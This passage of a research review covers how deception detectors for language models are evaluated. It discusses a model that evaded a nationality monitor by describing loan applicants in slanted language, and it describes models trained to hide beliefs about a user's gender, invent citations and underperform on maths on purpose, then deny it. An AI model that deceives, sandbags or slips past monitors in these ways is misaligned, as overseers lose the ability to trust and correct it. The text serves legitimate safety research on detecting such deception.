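Researchers also rely on human judgment when they interpret the output. To count mentions of testing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to decide which descriptions qualified, and had another model apply their criteria. Anthropic's public summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding Claude's "thoughts", a stronger claim than successful reconstruction can support.

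These methods are still less open to the charge of imposing a human idea than a probe trained on labels, because they could have produced descriptions that never mentioned falsehood, or mentioned it only for true sentences. They can therefore provide evidence against a human category, but they are poorly suited to finding a category that people have no words for.

### Checking what a model believes

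Researchers who find a signal without labels still have to test it, and most such tests need labels. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (November 2025) that evaluating a deception detector requires examples researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. These labels depend on what the model believes and wants.

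Smith and colleagues use the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching how it responds to a sceptical owner would help distinguish these explanations. The same question arises for a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may intend Alice to believe something false, or the name may just trigger a wrong answer.

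In a more realistic case, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. This evaded the monitor, but it could have come from a plan to conceal the reason or from a learned habit of tone.

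Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could count any statement the model believes is false as a lie, whatever the model's intention, but they would still have to know what it believes. They could read its beliefs from its written reasoning, which the paper considers sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They could also train a model to lie, but the same questions about its beliefs and motives would remain. The paper recommends changing the prompt in ways that should alter the model's beliefs and observing whether its behaviour changes too.

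### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

In a study published by the UK AI Security Institute in June 2026, Cooney tried to build models whose hidden beliefs researchers could verify. There was little evidence that most existing models trained to lie believed something other than what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green, for example, might have come to believe it or repeat it automatically.

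Cooney's team trained 13 models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some treated the user as a woman, or as a man, but denied having any information about the user's gender. Others invented citations, or deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, and denied this when asked. For each model, the team had the original Qwen model act out the behaviour under detailed instructions. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the transcripts, including the written reasoning.

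The researchers kept only transcripts in which the reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. The models had learned from written reasoning, so the reasoning they wrote might not reflect what was going on inside them. The researchers therefore also used tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery" requires a feminine verb ending if the speaker is a woman. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of such tasks for one Qwen version and 78% for the other. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, including ones that disguised the mathematics.

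The researchers compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies they catch and the share of honest replies they clear, so guessing gives 0.5. For the prompted lies, they told ordinary models either to lie or to be honest about trivia the models could answer correctly. Across the 31 open-weight models, the rank correlation between capability and detection ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. The table shows how the three detectors that didn't read the models' written reasoning performed when the same kinds of model had learned to lie through training.

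| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of this drop comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. Suppose a model's lies all score 3, its honest replies all score 2 and the threshold is 5. The detector ranks every lie above every honest reply, for an AUROC of 1, but it flags nothing, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. On the trained models, the dishonesty probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest replies.

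When the researchers gave ordinary models the original instructions to hide the user's gender, the dishonesty probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they seem to have trouble detecting this kind of lie in general. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, which suggests that the training caused its drop on the trained models.

The fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript and the written reasoning and judged whether the model had lied. It reached 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers verified the hidden beliefs in a way that gave it an advantage. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its written reasoning reveals the belief in 60 of them. A judge that catches 90% of those 60 and none of the others catches 54% of all the lies. If the researchers keep only the 60 as verified examples, the same judge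 appears to catch 90%.

In one of Cooney's examples, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, so the lie was easy for anyone reading the reasoning to see. The researchers also did not tell the models to hide their lies from the judge. The score therefore shows that a judge can recognise lies a model reveals in its reasoning, but gives little evidence about lies it doesn't reveal there.

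This circularity is hard to avoid because researchers need some way of detecting a hidden belief before they can verify it, and a detector that uses the same evidence will do well. The French translations are a more independent test because their grammar can reveal the belief without reference to the model's reasoning. But such tests show only that a model usually acts on the belief, not that the belief was active when the model denied having it.

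### Whether deception needs several probes

The dishonesty probe is trained on the same sentence under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. Researchers cut the sentence off before it makes a true or false claim, for example at "The blue whale is the", so the probe learns to detect the effect of the instruction rather than the truth of the sentence. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, asked whether one such probe can detect every kind of deception.

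Researchers trained 2,000 probes on the 9-billion-parameter assistant version of Gemma 2, varying the instructions, the sentences, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of sentences and 2.7% for the layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

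The original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest improvement was on a set of lies about known facts, where the original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697.

The 0.797 overstates what specialised probes would achieve in practice, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it did on the dataset. If 20 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70, chance might spread their measured scores between 0.65 and 0.75. Picking the highest would give 0.75, although no probe was better than the rest. In other experiments with artificial data, probes matched to a known kind of deception often beat the original probe, which suggests that some of the improvement is real.

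The study also doesn't rule out a good general probe, because its best single probe was trained on only one pair of instructions. Training on several kinds at once might work better, as it did for Ying and colleagues. Cooney found no improvement on prompted lies with the more varied training data from Natarajan and colleagues. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81 with that data and 0.84 without it.

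The kinds of deception also come from a human classification published in 1991, and another language model wrote the instructions for them. The results can show that these categories help researchers choose a probe, but not that the model divides deception this way. Needing several deception probes would not imply that the model has several truth signals either. A bluff and a concealed defect differ in motive and manner, and a probe trained on instructions may respond to those differences. A model could use the same truth signal in both cases and contradict it for different reasons.
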